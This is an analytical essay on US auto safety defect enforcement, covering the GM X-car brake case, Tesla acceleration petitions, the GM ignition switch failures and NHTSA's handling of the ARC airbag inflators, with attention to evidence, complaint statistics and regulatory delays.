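GM's remedy was a new proportioning valve, a part that limits the hydraulic pressure reaching the rear brakes in harder stops. Above a certain pressure, the original valve let 41% of further increases through to the rear brakes, while the new one nominally let through 27%. But NHTSA's tests that year indicated that the main cause was the rear brake linings, which had unusually high friction in some versions of the car. GAO found that NHTSA had reason to doubt the new valve would solve the problem but never formally told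 GM. NHTSA also kept the tests out of the public record until January 1983.

On January 14, 1983, NHTSA issued an initial decision against X-cars with the high-friction linings, and it later put their number at 240,000. Within four weeks GM agreed to recall them, again without conceding a defect, and NHTSA cancelled the public meeting it had scheduled. In March the agency demanded GM's internal documents, which included test drivers' reports of rear lock-ups before the cars went on sale. On August 3 the government sued to make GM recall all 1.1 million cars and pay about $4 million in penalties.

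In every earlier recall case to reach the courts, the agency had first completed its own proceedings and made a final decision. This time it went straight to court under another part of the Act, which requires manufacturers to act on safety defects they know about or should know about. Jackson later wrote that the government had come with "a reasonable suspicion, without the evidence to prove it". He still thought the suit was justified, because so many possibly uncontrollable cars might otherwise have stayed on the road. He had allotted six weeks for the trial, but it took 113 court days between March 1984 and May 1985, partly because both sides were still gathering evidence during the recesses.

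### What the drivers could prove

The government's main witnesses were 12 X-car drivers aged between 37 and 73, all with at least 20 years' experience. They described braking moderately at modest speeds and feeling the rear of the car swing out by 30 to 180 degrees. This had happened to each of them two to six times, with weeks, months or even years of normal driving in between. None had experienced it in any other car. Another 41 drivers gave similar accounts in depositions, which are sworn interviews outside court.

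To show how common the problem was, NHTSA's specialist in vehicle dynamics read 109 signed declarations from a sample of more than 2,000 complainants. He judged about three-quarters of them "consistent with" rear lock-up, and a statistician projected that more than 1,400 of the complaints were as well. Almost half of those came from owners of automatic cars that GM had never recalled. When the trial began, NHTSA classified more than 3,500 complaints as probable premature rear lock-ups, and more than 300 of those reported injuries or deaths. By February 1985 the total was over 4,000.

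The government had successfully used a similar projection in the wheels case, where owners could see that a wheel had broken. The X-car projection could show how many people had skidded and spun but not why, because the specialist counted any incident in which the driver braked and the car rotated sharply. Jackson compared this to a symptom that several illnesses can cause. Worn tires, a sloping road, a patch of ice on one side or a turn of the steering wheel could all have caused the same skid, and he did not believe that even an honest driver with a perfect memory could tell these causes apart.

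The D.C. Circuit added that 82.5% of the reported skids had happened on wet, snowy or icy roads. That made explanations other than a defect harder to rule out, but it was only limited evidence for GM, since a car prone to locking its rear wheels would also skid mostly on slippery roads.

GM's documents looked like better evidence. In one memo, a senior vice-president for engineering wrote, "Don't you know that you never lock the rear wheel brakes first?!!" In 1978, drivers on a deliberately harsh durability test reported premature rear lock-ups. Staff described the problem to senior executives, including GM's president, at a meeting in Arizona that December, and GM formed a task force of about 20 engineers and support staff. In January 1979 the task force recommended starting production on schedule but also proposed three changes to the rear brakes. GM made the changes during production and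 did not refit the cars already built, so about 294,000 had the original valve.

GM replied that the test drivers had felt a single rear wheel locking after its brake overheated. Engineers had found glazed or cracked linings only on the wheel that locked, and one locked wheel does not usually make a car spin, because the tire on the other side still grips. The appeals court thought the vice-president was wrong about brakes, since many manufacturers designed cars to lock the rear wheels first. Jackson accepted that the memos could have shown that GM knew of a defect if the government had proved one by other means. Without that proof, he saw them as a record of engineers arguing about an imperfect system.

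### Tests on 830 cars

Jackson based his decision mainly on test results. Between them, GM and NHTSA tested 302 X-cars, including 71 whose owners had complained, and 528 competing cars. In NHTSA's own tests, the X-cars were less likely than their rivals to lock the rear wheels first:

| Road surface | X-cars locking rear wheels first | Competing cars locking rear wheels first |
|---|---|---|
| High-grip asphalt | 35% | 92% |
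| Most slippery surface tested | 25% | 58% |

Engineers on both sides also measured braking efficiency, the hardest a car can brake before any axle locks, as a percentage of what the road's grip would allow. A car with ideal brake balance scores 100%. The worst X-cars scored about 70%, and some competing cars scored 60%. Nobody found a component that made X-cars lock their rear wheels early, and nobody reproduced the reported skids under controlled conditions. NHTSA's engineers tried combining the worst readings from different X-cars into one hypothetical car, but admitted this was speculation. Near the end of the trial, the agency's head of enforcement conceded that it had no engineering explanation for the complaints.

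The tests were strong evidence against badly balanced brakes in X-cars generally, but weaker evidence against a fault that comes and goes. A driver who had spun three times in four years might own a car that would pass a test on any given day. During the case the government suggested several parts that might be responsible, from the parking brake to corroded pins in the front brakes, but it never identified a mechanism that would cause such an intermittent fault.

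The comparison also mostly concerned cars with the linings and other parts that remained in use after the two recalls, so it is weaker evidence about the cars as GM first built them. GM's analysis found 35 complaints per 100,000 manual X-cars, all of which GM eventually recalled, and about 4 per 100,000 automatics. That difference suggests that some early versions may have been worse. The government could have argued that at least those versions were defective, but it claimed a defect in the whole 1980 model year and lost on all the cars.

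GM also compared accident rates, using two of NHTSA's databases and records from ten states. X-cars had skidding accidents no more often than similar cars, and usually less often. The government did not dispute the figures, but answered that rear lock-up was too rare to show up in them because drivers cause far more accidents. This was a reasonable objection, and the appeals judges called the arguments on the subject "substantial" and left them for another case.

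### A film clip that 53 million people saw

The government also used complaint numbers to connect the skids to the car. Bad roads and bad drivers affect every model, so if X-car owners complained far more often than other owners, the car would be the most likely cause. NHTSA told the court that it had received more reports of this kind of skid about the X-car than about any other car in the agency's history.

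But NHTSA had also helped to produce the complaints. When it issued its initial decision in January 1983, it gave television networks a film of an X-car spinning out of control, and an estimated 53 million people saw it. NHTSA did not tell the networks that the test surface was slippery or that the driver had been instructed not to ease off the brakes or steer against the skid. It later adopted a policy of disclosing how it conducts the tests it films. In the two weeks after the broadcast, GM and NHTSA received more reports of skidding X-cars than in the previous three and a half years. Of the sampled complaints that the agency classed as consistent with rear lock-up, 91% mentioned the publicity.

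The appeals court therefore looked at complaints from before the broadcast. It counted only 124 complaints of skidding among the 611,651 cars whose brakes matched the versions left after the recalls, or about one for every 4,900 cars. That rate was slightly lower than the rate for some older Dodges and Plymouths that NHTSA had investigated for the same problem and cleared. Thirteen other models had complaint rates at least as high as the X-car's.

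The judges reasoned that a driver who spins on a wet road normally blames the road, but after seeing the film might blame the car and complain to the government. They did not think the later complainants had invented their skids.

The early complaint figures were less clear than the appeals court suggested. Jackson recorded about 700 complaints to GM alone before the broadcast, including 237 about cars with automatic transmissions that GM never recalled, and he called the early complaint rate "unusually high". Neither court explained why the appeals court's count was smaller, though it may cover only confirmed reports of skidding. Jackson admitted that the reasons for the early complaints might never be known.

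NHTSA's delays made this much worse. GAO had criticized the agency for not issuing a press release when it opened the formal investigation in 1981, because press releases bring in reports from the public. GAO had also found that NHTSA did not hire a contractor to interview affected owners until March 1983, nearly 21 months into that investigation and two months after the film. If investigators had interviewed a random sample of X-car owners and a matching sample of other owners in 1980, they would have had a comparison that later publicity could not affect. An agency cannot stay silent about a suspected danger just to protect its statistics, so it has to collect the data early.

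### What the appeal court decided

Judge Starr, writing for the D.C. Circuit, described the case as "highly fact-specific" and kept the holding narrow. The court held that even if the government had made a prima facie case, Jackson had not erred in finding that it failed to prove a defect across the class of cars. The government bore the burden of persuasion throughout.

Starr wrote that the court was not holding that complaints alone "can never suffice" to make a prima facie case. The X-car complaints were not enough because drivers could not judge whether a skid was premature, and because publicity had distorted the number of complaints.

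Starr kept the Wheels rule that the government need not explain a fault in engineering terms, but he added that a judge may count the lack of an explanation against the government when its case rests on circumstantial evidence. In practice, an explanation is therefore close to essential whenever something other than the product could have caused the incidents.

Starr also rejected the government's attempt to exclude GM's tests. Relying on Wheels and Pitman Arms, the government had argued that once it showed enough failures, a manufacturer could respond only by proving gross abuse or that the failures were harmless. Starr replied that the earlier cases involved many broken parts. When the dispute is about whether the product failed at all, test results are directly relevant.

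Jackson had also ruled for GM on the ground that even a proven defect would not create an unreasonable risk. He weighed the severity of the harm, its frequency compared with other cars, and the consequences of a remedy. NHTSA wanted the brakes changed so that the front wheels would be more likely to lock before the rear ones, which he found would have lengthened stopping distances. The appeals court did not decide whether this reasoning was correct.

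The court decided that both of GM's recalls were legally voluntary, even if the threat of a lawsuit had forced them in practice. GM therefore had no legal duty to make them adequate. It also did not have to print NHTSA's hotline number in its letters to owners, as the regulations required for a mandatory recall. An agency that settles for a voluntary fix, without an admission or finding of a defect, may have little control over whether the fix works.

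### When every manufacturer has the same fault

The tests showed that X-cars were no worse than their competitors, but not that they were safe. More than half the competing cars in each sample locked their rear wheels first on a moderately slippery surface. Shortly before the trial ended, NHTSA proposed a new brake standard that would require front wheels to lock first in most conditions, starting with 1992 models. The agency evidently thought the whole industry's practice needed to change.

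It still makes sense to compare a car with its competitors, because the Act forbids only unreasonable risk, and what other companies achieve at a similar price is evidence of what is reasonable. It would also be odd to make only GM repair a feature that Ford, Chrysler, Toyota and Honda shared. Regulators usually address a common hazard with a new standard, which binds every manufacturer. But a standard takes years to write and normally applies only to new products, so it would not have protected people already driving 1980 models.

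Peer comparison is most useful for deciding whether the product caused the incidents. If similar cars skid just as often, the cause is probably not specific to the X-car. The D.C. Circuit used the tests for this purpose, and it never said that a dangerous feature becomes acceptable once every car has it. If half of every manufacturer's wheels broke in normal use, comparing manufacturers would not reveal the defect. A regulator needs some outside measure of acceptable performance for a shared hazard, and would need one for a weakness that every leading AI model had.

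NHTSA relied on a peer comparison in March 2026, when it denied a petition to recall about 2.26 million Teslas. The petitioner argued that one-pedal driving, in which lifting the foot from the accelerator slows the car and drivers seldom touch the brake, makes people more likely to press the wrong pedal in an emergency. He wanted Tesla to add a device that would make drivers use the brake before coming to a complete stop. The first reason NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) gives for the denial is that one-pedal driving is common among electric car makers and that Teslas "are not unique in this respect".

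The agency also found only a handful of relevant collisions, and data from the cars showed that they had responded correctly to their drivers. Neither the peer comparison nor the car data really answers the petition. If one-pedal driving causes drivers to press the wrong pedal, it would do so in other companies' cars too, and the data would show a car responding correctly to the wrong pedal. A better test would compare how often drivers make pedal mistakes in one-pedal and conventional cars. The small number of collisions and the agency's remark that it knew of no evidence that the proposed device would have prevented them are stronger reasons for the denial.

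### When the driver may be to blame

The case of Ford's automatic transmissions had already shown how hard it is to prove a defect when the driver plays some part in the incident. NHTSA had over 23,000 reports from owners that cars left in park had slipped into reverse, nearly six times as many reports as it would later have for the X-car. In its initial decision, the agency also found a much higher failure rate in Ford's vehicles than in other companies' and attributed the difference to features unique to Ford.

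NHTSA still settled without requiring a recall. Ford denied the defect, and NHTSA could not show what in the transmission made it slip. Drivers might have left the lever short of park. When a consumer group challenged the settlement, the D.C. Circuit upheld it in 1982, partly because the government would have had great difficulty proving a defect when the problem seemed to depend critically on how driver and vehicle interacted. The decision is hard to reconcile with the wheels case, in which Leventhal had required manufacturers to allow for ordinary, foreseeable carelessness. If thousands of people failed to engage park properly in Fords and far fewer did so in other cars, it would seem fair to suspect the design of the Ford lever.

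Toyota's problem with sudden acceleration led to a much more thorough search for a hidden cause. In 2009 and 2010 the company recalled millions of cars because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal or the pedal itself could stick. Some owners reported surges that neither fault seemed to explain, and people suspected the electronic throttle. NHTSA asked NASA engineers to examine its circuits and software. In February 2011 the engineers reported that they had found no electronic fault that would account for the surges, but they warned that this did not prove one could not occur. They had found a theoretical way for two faults in the pedal sensors to open the throttle undetected, but no sign of it in the repair records.

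The more likely a search is to find a fault that exists, the more it proves when it finds none. Testing a brake for a steady imbalance is fairly simple. But a rare combination of electrical faults could escape a great deal of testing, and if the car is now behaving normally, an engineer may have only the driver's account to go on.

Modern cars often record what happened, which reduces this problem. NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021) examined claims that Teslas accelerated by themselves. The agency reviewed 217 crashes and had recorded data for 118. In 97% of the sudden-acceleration crashes with data, the accelerator had reached at least 85% of its travel. In 90% there was no braking, and in the rest the brakes came on less than a second before impact. In one incident, an owner watched his empty, parked car move down a driveway, which seemed to rule out driver error.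 The log showed no power going to the motors, and investigators concluded that the car had slid on fresh snow.

The drivers in the X-car case had no comparable data. Records of brake pressure and wheel speed from each skid might have settled whether the rear wheels had locked early. But Tesla's logs have limits. NHTSA had no data for 99 of the crashes, and much of the data it did have came from Tesla. The logs also record pedal sensor readings, which may not match the position of the driver's foot.

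However, the pedal's design makes a false reading unlikely. It has two sensors with separate power supplies, and their voltages must differ by a fixed ratio, so a fault would have to produce the voltages of a hard press in both at once. The locations of the crashes also suggest driver error. Of the 211 crashes that might have involved sudden acceleration, 86% happened in places such as parking lots and driveways, and all happened where a driver would be expected to brake. An electronic fault should also occur on open roads, although it might cause fewer crashes there.

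A later petition challenged the reliability of the logs. Ronald Belt, whose analysis the earlier petitioner had cited, argued that a flaw in the inverter, which supplies current to the motor, could disturb the car's 12-volt electrical system. According to InsideEVs' *NHTSA Investigating Tesla Unintended Acceleration Once Again*, he said that Tesla's diagnostics would not detect this as a fault. If so, a log showing no fault would not rule one out. NHTSA could not dismiss the theory by citing the logs again, and it asked Tesla for more information.

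On December 4, 2026, NHTSA denied Belt's petition, which by then covered an estimated 2.2 million cars. Lee-Jones (2026), in *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition*, quotes the agency's finding of "no basis to correlate the petitioner's hypothesis" with the reported incidents. The agency concluded that driver error was the likely cause, as Claims Journal's *Recall of 2.2 Million Tesla Vehicles Over Acceleration Claims Rejected* (2026) reported. This finding applies to the incidents the agency reviewed and does not show that the electronics could never fail. The review took nearly three and a half years, although the legal limit was 120 days.

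## The General Motors ignition switch: how a regulator missed a defect

In the X-car case, NHTSA had thousands of complaints but could not explain what caused the problem. Two decades later, a Wisconsin state trooper worked out why the air bags in a small Chevrolet had failed to deploy, and his report reached NHTSA in June 2007. Nobody at the agency followed it up. GM recalled the first cars in February 2014, and no court ever had to decide whether they were defective.

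### How a weak switch disabled the air bags

To drive a Chevrolet Cobalt, the owner turned the key to "run". The neighboring positions were "accessory", which powered the radio but not the engine, and "off". Inside the switch, a spring and a small plunger held the key in place. GM specified that moving the key from run to accessory should take a torque, or twisting force, of at least 15 newton-centimeters, roughly what a 150-gram weight exerts when hung from the end of a ten-centimeter lever.

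The switch that GM fitted was weaker than that. GM admitted the history in a statement of facts attached to the *Verified Complaint* (2015) filed by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. In tests in 2001 and early 2002, the supplier repeatedly scored the switch "Not OK". A stronger version risked electrical problems, delay and extra cost. The engineer in charge wrote that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and told the supplier to carry on. GM put the part in the Saturn Ion in 2002, then in the Cobalt and several other small cars.

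A knee brushing the key ring could be enough to turn the key out of the run position, and some owners reported the same after hitting a bump. The head of the key had a slot instead of a round hole, so the ring could slide to one side and turn the key with more leverage. When the key slipped, the engine stopped and the driver lost power steering and power brakes. The module that fires the air bags also lost power, so the front air bags did not inflate if the car then hit a tree.

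### What GM knew

Customers, journalists and GM's own staff began reporting stalls almost at once. In June 2005 two GM safety executives drove a Cobalt and found that a knee could switch it off. GM acknowledged this publicly but told a newspaper it was not a safety issue. Its engineers considered and rejected a new key head that would have cost less than a dollar a car.

GM hired Valukas, an outside lawyer, to find out why the recall took so long. In *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2014), he told the Senate that the engineers weighed cost because they did not realize the air bags would fail and so did not see a safety defect. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Some GM employees had understood by 2001 that the air bag module would shut down with the ignition. The manager responsible for the Cobalt's performance thought that losing power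 steering and brakes was potentially dangerous in itself. In March 2010 GM recalled Cobalts for an unrelated steering fault and conceded that loss of power steering alone was a safety defect.

GM's first notice to dealers, in February 2005, described the problem as a stall. The manager who controlled the wording of the later bulletin kept the word "stall" out to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention. The bulletin offered a plastic insert that turned the key's slot into a hole, but only to customers who complained. About 430 customers had received one by 2014.

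### A new part under the old number

In April 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch authorized a stronger one with a longer plunger. He kept the old part number, against GM's normal practice, so nobody could tell the two switches apart without opening them. Cars built from about the end of 2006 were much safer, but investigators could see no obvious reason why in GM's records.

According to Fortune (2014), a GM safety engineer asked him directly in 2009 about changes to the switch, and he replied that there had been no relevant change. He gave a similar answer in 2012. He has denied wrongdoing, and Fortune also reported that he testified he did not remember authorizing the new switch.

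By 2011 GM's lawyers and engineers had noticed that in several crashes where the air bags did not deploy, the car's data recorder showed the ignition in the accessory or off position. In spring 2012 a GM group went to a salvage yard to look for an electrical fault. One of them noticed how easily the key turned in a Cobalt, and they sent a colleague to a tackle shop for scales used to weigh fish so they could measure the force needed to turn it. They returned in May with better instruments and confirmed that in most of the 2003 to 2007 cars, this force was below specification.

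GM still did not recall the cars. Staff spent the next year and a half choosing a remedy and trying to explain why later cars were unaffected. In April 2013, a lawyer suing GM over a death in Georgia showed the engineer X-ray photographs of a short plunger and a long one, which explained the difference.

Valukas blamed the unchanged part number for years of confusion, and it certainly slowed GM down before 2012. It is a poor excuse for the delay after that, because GM needed to know which cars were dangerous to recall them, but not why the others were safe. An unannounced change to an AI model could mislead investigators in the same way the unchanged part number did.

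### What NHTSA had in its files

Between January 2003 and the recall, NHTSA received 9,266 complaints about the cars involved, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit by the department's internal watchdog. GM had also sent about 15,600 field reports, which are accounts of faults from outside its dealerships, and about 2,000 reports of death or injury claims. Most of this material probably had nothing to do with the switch. The reports that did were hard to find, because GM and NHTSA's contractors had filed them under different headings:

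| Report | What it described | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's complaint, September 2003 | Engine stopped when a knee hit the keys, twice at 65 mph | Headlight switch; unknown |
| GM field report, March 2005 | Car stalled on a highway when a knee hit the key holder | Engine and cooling |
| GM dealer bulletin, filed February 2007 | Key turning by accident, loss of electrical systems | Steering |
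| GM field report, May 2007 | Ignition turned off when a knee hit the key ring | Electrical |
| GM death report on the Wisconsin crash | Trooper linked the switch to the air bag failure | None of the listed systems |

In October 2006, a crash in Wisconsin killed two teenagers in a 2005 Cobalt. The trooper who investigated found the ignition in the accessory position. He searched NHTSA's website, found five complaints of Cobalts shutting off while being driven, and concluded that the key had probably turned and disabled the air bags. He also found GM's bulletin to dealers, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). GM had his report on file from 2007, but none of its engineers investigating the switch remembered seeing it before 2014.

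Two ODI employees read the same report in 2007, and neither noted his conclusion. One of them, an air bag specialist, recorded that the ignition was in the accessory position, but he blamed the long gap between the first and last impacts for the air bags not deploying. A team from Indiana University studied the crash for NHTSA and also named the switch as a possible cause. The crash investigation staff told the auditors that they sent the study to ODI in April 2007, but ODI said its staff had not reviewed it. According to HeraldNet's *House panel*, NHTSA's investigators told Congress that they learned of GM's bulletin only after the recall. The bulletin had been filed under "Steering" in NHTSA's database for seven years.

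### Two decisions not to investigate

In September 2007 an ODI screener proposed an investigation into air bags that failed to open in Cobalts and Ions. He cited 29 crashes, 11 injuries and four deaths. A panel rejected the proposal in November without recording why.

*The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (Friedman, 2014), later testimony to Congress by the agency's acting head, explains why the agency missed the defect. The two cars did not appear to have more crashes with unopened air bags than comparable models. Some of the occupants had not worn seat belts, and some of the cars had left the road and hit several things in succession. Designers program air bags not to open in some crashes of this kind, so an unopened air bag did not prove a fault. ODI's staff also believed that the air bags stayed armed for up to 60 seconds after the power failed.

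The last belief was the most damaging, because if it had been true, the position of the key would hardly have mattered. Friedman said that GM's service literature supported it. ODI could still have asked GM what happened when a driver turned the key to the accessory position, or tested this on a car itself. The screener's file included an interview with an owner who mentioned the crash study that pointed to the switch.

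Peer comparison helped GM in the X-car case because it showed that the cars were no worse than others. In the ignition switch case it was misleading, because ODI compared all reported air bag failures, whatever the cause, and a fault behind only some of them could easily go unnoticed in the total. The result also depended on what ODI counted. When its analysts compared 22 models with possible air bag problems in 2011, the Cobalt ranked 15th for consumer complaints but second for injuries and fourth for deaths. Complaints are a weak guide to a fault like this because some of the people who would have complained are killed, and survivors may not know that the air bag should have opened.

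The panel asked for the cars to be watched, and NHTSA's head of enforcement wrote that the proposal looked like "one we want to jump on". The screener assigned to watch them left in 2008, and his manager never reassigned the job.

In February 2010 new complaints led another screener to look at the proposal again. He dropped it because the rate of complaints had fallen by nearly half. Ditlow (2014), who ran the Center for Auto Safety, argued that the shared part number had caused the fall by mixing good switches with bad ones. That seems unlikely, since Friedman's figures were for the 2005 and 2006 models, which GM built largely or entirely with the old switch. The rate may instead have fallen because owners complain less as their cars age.

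Friedman correctly told Congress that GM had held critical information. A year later, NHTSA went further and admitted in its own review that it had not pushed back when GM gave incomplete answers (Morgan, 2015, *Government investigators blast NHTSA in new safety report*). The inspector general did not examine whether GM had told NHTSA everything. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014) blamed both GM and NHTSA, and committee staff called the agency's failure to explore the switch theory "inexcusable".

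NHTSA's evidence in 2007 would probably not have won a lawsuit, but it was surely enough to start asking questions. NHTSA's lawyers told the auditors that to force a recall, the agency must prove severity and either frequency or root cause. The ODI manager who supervised the screeners wanted all three before anyone proposed an investigation, which was stricter than the lawyers' standard for forcing a recall. Screeners also had to find the root cause without the manufacturer's engineering files.

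### Cars recalled, deaths and penalties

GM's first recall covered about 700,000 cars, and by the end of March 2014 the total had passed two million. Fortune (2015) put the total at about 2.6 million worldwide. The inspector general's figure of 8.7 million in the United States presumably includes GM's later recalls of other models for similar ignition problems. A planning slide published in the U.S. House of Representatives' *2005-2007 Cobalt/Pursuit/G5 Ignition Switch* (2014) estimated that repairing 778,563 cars would cost $41.3 million, or about $53 each. The key that GM had rejected would have cost less than a dollar.

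GM at first linked 13 deaths to the switch. It then set up a compensation fund under the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg, who received 4,343 claims and accepted 399. The accepted claims covered 124 deaths and 275 injuries, and the fund paid $594.5 million, CNNMoney (2015) reported. Feinberg was settling claims, so 124 is not a judicial finding, and GM still acknowledged only 15 deaths in September 2015. But if his count is roughly right, GM's first count was too low by a factor of about nine. His count is equivalent to about one death for every 21,000 cars recalled, compared with one failure in 540 for the GM truck wheels.

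GM avoided a trial by signing a deferred prosecution agreement. The government would drop the charges after three years if GM kept to the agreement. GM forfeited $900 million and accepted an independent monitor. Prosecutors had charged it with concealing facts from a regulator and with wire fraud, because Congress had not made it a crime just to fail to report a defect. Part of the fraud involved used cars. After GM's staff knew of the danger, its dealers sold about 800 with the bad switch, and GM's certificates assured the buyers that the ignition had passed inspection.

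NHTSA could impose only a small fine by comparison. Its maximum for a related series of violations was $35 million, which GM agreed to pay in May 2014. Congress raised the limit to $105 million the following year.

### Five working days

A manufacturer must report a safety defect to NHTSA within five working days of determining that the defect exists. In spring 2012, some GM staff knew that the ignition switch could disable the air bags. Counting from then, GM missed the deadline by about 20 months.

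Under GM's procedures, only a committee of three vice-presidents could decide that a defect existed, and no employee could report a defect to NHTSA until the committee had done so. Staff kept the switch away from the committee by discussing it in "offline" meetings. In November 2013, staff told NHTSA that GM took an average of 13 days to decide on a recall once a case entered the company's formal process. The switch had entered that process two days earlier, after about 804 days of investigation.

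If the five days ran only from a formal decision, a company could avoid the duty by never deciding. The government rejected that reading and judged GM by what its engineers, lawyers and safety managers knew, much as it had argued in the X-car case that a manufacturer must act on defects it should know about. This is the better rule, but it is hard to enforce in time. NHTSA learned only after the recall what GM's staff had known.

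### Early warning reports

Congress had tried to solve this problem before, when it passed the TREAD Act in the autumn of 2000. Firestone tires had come apart on Ford Explorers and killed many people, and it emerged that year that Ford had already replaced such tires in other countries. Under the Act, manufacturers must tell NHTSA about foreign recalls of similar vehicles and submit early warning reports every quarter. These contain counts of complaints, warranty claims, property damage claims and dealers' reports by type of fault, and details of every claim of death or injury.

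The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found that NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) made little use of the counts manufacturers reported. NHTSA's rules gave manufacturers 24 categories to cover vehicles with more than 15,000 parts, and ODI would not advise them which to choose. Some manufacturers avoided the word "fire" and wrote "strange odor" instead. ODI had never used its power to inspect manufacturers' records, and its director said it relied on the "honor system". One manufacturer left about 1,700 death and injury claims out of its reports. ODI's staff questioned its figures in late 2011 or early 2012 but did nothing more until the company admitted the omission in October 2014.

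ODI's analysis was weak too. Its staff ran statistical tests without first working out what results to expect if no car had a defect, so they could not tell a real trend from chance. In 2012 GM began sending documents in a newer Word format that ODI's software could not read. Thirteen field reports that may have concerned the switch arrived over the next two years, and ODI's staff read only one of them before the recall.

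The regulator's staff relied on complaints from the public. In 2014 one employee sorted about 330 of these a day, in roughly half his working time, and forwarded about one in ten. He had forwarded 27 of the last 926 complaints about the recalled GM cars.

The death and injury claims were more promising. The Center for Auto Safety (2014) argued that GM's own reports revealed deaths from the switch as early as 2004, and it criticized Valukas for ignoring them. Such claims arrive before a company admits a defect, and they are harder for the company to leave out by choosing a convenient category. But the Wisconsin case shows that somebody still has to read the documents behind them.

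### Compulsory orders, rewards and audits

NHTSA can also order a manufacturer to hand over information. On March 4, 2014, after GM had announced the recall, NHTSA sent it a special order demanding documents and answers under oath about the delay. NHTSA's lawyers told the auditors that ODI could compel answers before it opened an investigation, but the screeners' manager said they generally did not do so, and three screeners did not know they could. In the X-car case, too, NHTSA obtained GM's most revealing test reports only after two recalls.

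In December 2015 Congress added rewards for insiders. Employees and contractors of manufacturers, parts suppliers and dealerships can receive 10% to 30% of the penalties collected if their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. NHTSA made its first award in 2021, paying more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer who had reported engine defects.

A reward for reporting the defect might have shortened the last 20 months of GM's silence, when several engineers and managers knew enough to report it. It would have done less in 2005, because the people who knew about the stalls did not connect them with the air bags.

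NHTSA accepted all 17 of the inspector general's recommendations in 2015, but it had been slow to carry out earlier ones. In a follow-up audit, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2016) found that ODI had written a training plan in response to a 2011 recommendation but never put it into effect. Three of the screeners who handled air bag cases had received no training in air bags.

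Delays often began before ODI opened an investigation. In 2015 the auditors found that the panel that chose cases had met five times in nine months, instead of monthly as planned. It had left one proposal about failing steering undecided for more than a year, although ODI's investigators wanted to open a case. In 2023 the inspector general reported that ODI was still missing its deadlines for completing investigations.

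## ARC airbag inflators: proving a rare but lethal failure

NHTSA overlooked the ignition switch partly because an air bag that doesn't deploy in a crash can look normal. When inflators made by ARC Automotive of Tennessee failed, the failure was obvious, because they burst and threw metal at the people in the car. But NHTSA had confirmed only seven of these ruptures on American roads, among about 51 million inflators. It began seeking a recall of all the inflators in 2023, then backed away at the end of 2024.

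### How an inflator bursts

ARC's inflator is a round metal canister that holds compressed gas and a propellant. In a crash, an igniter lights the propellant, which heats the gas. The gas flows up the center support, a hollow post in the middle of the canister, and out through a hole at the top into the air bag. That hole is the only exit, so if something blocks it, the pressure rises until the canister breaks. The center support typically stretches, snaps in two and shoots out, often toward the driver's face or neck.

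NHTSA's supplemental decision in the Federal Register (2024) traced the problem to friction welding. A machine spins one metal part against another until friction melts them together, and surplus metal, called weld flash, builds up along the seam. ARC put a pin through the exit hole during welding to keep the flash out, but a loose piece could still block the hole when the air bag fired. A poorly bonded weld could also give way. ARC used this process at five plants in four countries, and Delphi used it to make about 11 million of the inflators under license.

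### From two ruptures to a recall request

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in July 2015, after reports of a rupture in Ohio in 2009 and one in New Mexico in 2014. In July 2016 an ARC inflator killed a driver in Canada, and the agency moved to an engineering analysis the next month. The analysis lasted more than six years, and five more inflators ruptured in the United States during that time. One of them killed Marlene Beaudoin, a mother of ten, in a minor crash in Michigan in 2021, according to TTNews' *NHTSA Retreats From Massive ARC Air Bag Recall*.

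NHTSA asked for a recall on April 27, 2023. Two weeks later ARC Automotive (2023) refused, describing the seven ruptures as random, one-off manufacturing anomalies. The agency made its initial decision that September, held a public meeting in October, and answered some of the objections in a supplemental decision in August 2024. By then the agency had counted at least seven people injured and one killed in the United States. Four more inflators had ruptured abroad, including the one in Canada. The recall would have covered about 49 million vehicles from 13 manufacturers.

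### How rare the ruptures are

ARC compared the seven ruptures with the whole population of inflators, which gives a rate of about one in 7.3 million. NHTSA objected that an inflator can burst only when it fires, and most never do. It estimated that 1,349,802 inflators had fired between 2000 and 2023, a rate of one rupture in 192,829 deployments. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that officials at the 2023 meeting had put the odds at one in 370,000. The estimated risk nearly doubled only because NHTSA had lowered its estimate of past deployments.

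A rate based on only seven ruptures is also imprecise. Even if the number of deployments is exactly right and ruptures occur at random, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 480,000 deployments to one in 94,000.

NHTSA's denominator is better for judging how dangerous an inflator is in a crash, but the harm from leaving the inflators in place also depends on how many will deploy in future. The expected number of ruptures is the number of future deployments divided by 192,829. If there are as many future deployments as there had been by 2023, about seven more ruptures are expected. If there are half as many, 3.5 are expected, and the chance of no further ruptures is only 3%. NHTSA therefore had good reason to predict more.

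The total harm would still be small. Every American rupture hurt someone and one in seven was fatal, so seven more ruptures would mean about one more death. Even if half the cars have already been scrapped, carmakers would have to replace more than three million inflators to prevent each rupture.

### Severity against frequency

NHTSA conceded that "the overwhelming majority" of the inflators would never rupture, but argued that the few ruptures mattered because they were so severe. An owner gets no warning, an inspection cannot find the fault, and a rupture can kill people in a crash they would otherwise have walked away from. ARC's own engineers had given this kind of failure a severity score of 10 out of 10 in their planning documents.

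NHTSA relied heavily on Judge Wright's ruling against GM in the carburetor case. But Wright only had to decide whether an admitted defect was dangerous enough to require a recall. With ARC, everybody agreed that a rupture was dangerous, and the dispute was over whether 51 million inflators were defective. The agency used the severity of the harm to help answer that question too.

This stretches the "significant number of failures" that the court required in the wheels case. The projected failure rate for the GM wheels was roughly 350 times the ARC rate per deployment. NHTSA could fairly reply that the threshold is lower for critical parts like inflators, but it never said what failure rate would be trivial for an inflator. When commenters pointed to its published grid of severity and frequency, NHTSA answered that the grid only helps staff decide what to investigate.

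Some commenters, citing the wheels case, also wanted NHTSA to weigh the cost of the recall. The agency replied, as Wright had, that cost mattered only for parts that wear out, and added that manufacturers already design inflators never to rupture. But if cost is irrelevant and any expected rupture is too many, this argument would justify a recall however low the failure rate, even though no factory can make 51 million of any product without a few dangerous faults.

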